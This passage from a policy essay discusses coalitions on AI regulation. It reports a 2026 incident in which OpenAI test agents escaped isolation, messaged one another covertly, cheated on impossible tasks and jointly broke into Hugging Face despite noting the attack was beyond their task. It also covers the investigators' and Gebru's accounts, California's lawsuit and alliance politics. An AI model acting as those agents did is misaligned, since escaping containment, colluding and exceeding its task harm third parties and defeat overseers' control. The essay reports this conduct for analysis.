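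Agreement on a measure can hide disagreement about its details. A rule that a qualified person must check AI translations protects a translator and her clients if AI translates badly. If AI translates well, the rule only delays her dismissal, and she needs retraining or an income.

### Two accounts of one break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them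 joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by accident, and they began looking for ways to cheat. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test was scored. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

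Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the parrot paper, gave a very different account to The Paper, a Chinese news site, in October. She said OpenAI had trained models to exploit weaknesses in software and then tested them, and the models did what they had been trained to do. Proper isolation from the internet, she said, would have contained them. She thinks talk of a runaway superintelligence lets a company avoid questions about its poor security, and that companies could use the same excuse when a chatbot says something dangerous to a child.

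Gebru still calls LLMs stochastic parrots, but she takes for granted that they can break into computers. Her explanation is incomplete because training in hacking explains the agents' skill but not why they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. Her claims about the test environment are stronger. The investigators could not have contradicted them, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well its safeguards worked, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary with the same title. The two accounts therefore mostly cover different questions.

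Gebru also doubts that METR is independent, since its donors and staff move in the same circles as the companies. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also admit that they worried companies might stop inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

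Some people who take the danger seriously share part of Gebru's complaint. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report criticised OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. METR wants outsiders to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Gebru wants experienced cybersecurity experts to examine the companies' practices, and one law could provide for both kinds of investigation.

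### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, sued OpenAI over the break-in, drawing on both accounts. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and argues, much as Gebru does, that the attack was entirely foreseeable. In the next paragraph he writes that OpenAI's models can find new weaknesses in networks and carry out attacks by themselves. He later quotes current and former employees who fear a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

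Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, in violation of the state's unfair competition law, and of creating a public nuisance. A court can decide both claims without asking whether a model understands anything. But Bonta's case does depend on the models being able to hack, because OpenAI could hardly have foreseen an attack otherwise, so a critic who argued that the models don't work would be helping the defence.

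According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is true, it is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting, whether or not one thinks the models are intelligent. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A safety researcher could take this reply as confirmation that the problem is general, while Gebru could take it as another excuse.

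Gebru and a safety researcher would probably disagree about when the problem was solved. If OpenAI built a test environment that no agent could leave, that would resolve Gebru's main complaint about this incident. A safety researcher would still worry about what such agents would do once a company connected them to the internet on purpose.

### Alliances across the divide

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws followed a campaign by people who rarely agree. Justen lists the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the same side as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Supporters of the moratorium tried again that November, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. More than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against the second attempt. So did 36 state attorneys general, including California's, according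 to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

These votes and letters are weak evidence of what anyone thought of LLMs. As Leicht points out, a broad moratorium threatens the law each group cares about most, so child-safety groups and trade unions can oppose it together without agreeing on what should replace it.

A smaller group agreed on much more. In July 2025, some of the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a tool that will spread slowly, attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, five writers from the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and no AI in control of critical systems.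 They still disagree about "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything people do. The three *AI 2027* writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it, while Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think it would need slow feedback from the real world.

All five also agreed that a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI inside a company, would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen, so people can support some measures against a danger they doubt. Suppose that a measure would prevent a harm of size H, that the harm would otherwise happen with probability p, and that the measure costs c. It is worth having if

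p × H > c

Suppose the danger, if real, would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is real expects a loss of 10, so they should accept a reporting rule that costs 1 but reject a pause that costs 100. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent expects a loss of 500 and should accept both. Doubters can therefore support cheap precautions, but they would need to be much more confident that the danger is real to support a pause.

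One of the group's shared forecasts already looks doubtful. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but it was producing important mathematics by the autumn of 2026. Their policy proposals still stand, because none depends on that forecast. However, all five expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so nobody in the group thought it was a con.

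*The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 statement against Anthropic, brought together a much wider range of people. Its signers accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public, and of lobbying for rules that suit it. They include Nate Soares, who is Yudkowsky's co-author, several leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism as "BasedBeffJezos". Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter also signed, as did Émile Torres, who has written with Gebru against the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signers a "rare coalition".

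People who disagree about AI can all sign because the wording attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so signers don't have to believe it themselves. Soares can sign because he thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. An accelerationist can sign because he thinks Anthropic uses safety to shut out rivals, and a critic can sign because she thinks the safety talk is advertising.

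### Agreeing on a measure or on a word

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend a kind of alliance taken from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and set aside their reasons. It suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. They were writing about researchers who worry about AI's near-term harms and those who worry about its long-term harms, and they suggested that both could support rules on military AI and on disinformation.

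Stix and Maas also give historical reasons for working together. They think the field of nanotechnology lost a chance to influence policy when a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 reduced the debate to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. The third case is the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Three cases can't prove that unity works, since united campaigns also fail.

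Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can break down suddenly, because the parties never worked out where their agreement ended. It is worse when people agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which hides their differences without producing a policy.

In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar problem, which he called a "conflationary alliance". People unite around a word that each understands differently, and they have a reason to keep it vague, because a clear definition would split them. His example was "consciousness", which people had defined for him in many different ways.

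A law that protects whistleblowers is an incompletely theorized agreement, because its supporters all know what it requires even if they disagree about why it is needed. The statement about Anthropic is closer to a conflationary alliance, because its supporters can mean different things by "safe". Soares would presumably want Anthropic to stop trying to build superintelligence, while an accelerationist might be satisfied if it stopped lobbying. Such a statement can still embarrass a company just before it sells shares to the public, but legislators can't turn it into law because it doesn't specify what the company must do.

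"Slow down" is ambiguous in the same way. Gebru told The Paper that she wants enough time for proper testing, but she objects that "slowing AI down" implies there is only one road to follow. She would prefer small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. A two-year pause might give Yudkowsky some of what he wants, but Gebru would still see the same companies building the same kind of model afterwards.

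### Whom safety advocates should work with

Leicht thinks that safety advocates have joined the wrong alliance. Voters care most about jobs and children, so the groups that campaign on those issues will dominate any broad coalition on AI. Suppose a child-safety bill includes a clause on testing the most advanced models, and the industry offers to drop its opposition if the clause is removed. The child-safety groups would have little reason to risk their bill to keep the clause. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started with $100 million and could concentrate on removing such clauses.

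Leicht therefore wants a deal between safety advocates and accelerationists, who at least view the technology the same way. Congress would override some state AI laws in return for passing narrow but strong federal rules for the most advanced models. These would include at least light testing before release, or some regulation of the developers. Safety advocates would agree not to add clauses about other harms. Leicht wants the talks to begin in private, because safety advocates would lose allies if the deal collapsed after they had shown interest.

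The best argument for the broader alliance is that the same few companies decide what to build and release whether AI is a parrot or nearly a superintelligence. Rules that make those companies answer to the public reduce both kinds of harm. Audits and incident reports would also give safety researchers evidence to argue for stricter rules later. The broad alliance has defeated the moratorium twice, and Bonta is using state law against OpenAI. A federal override might leave general laws of that kind alone, but safety advocates would give up some state powers in exchange for rules that an administration friendly to accelerationists would have to enforce.

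Leicht can answer that blocking a law is easier than passing one, and that both of those victories blocked something. This is his best point, and it matters most for capability thresholds and limits on AI-run research, which critics have little reason to support. But accelerationists also have little reason to accept such rules unless they get something valuable in return, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws already gave them part of what they wanted without any concession on safety.

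A private deal would also make it harder for safety advocates to work with critics. When technology executives signed voluntary safety standards with Trump at the White House in September 2026, Gebru called it a performance and said that warnings about runaway models had made it easier for companies to regulate themselves. If safety advocates negotiated in secret with the industry's allies to override state laws, she would have a much stronger case.
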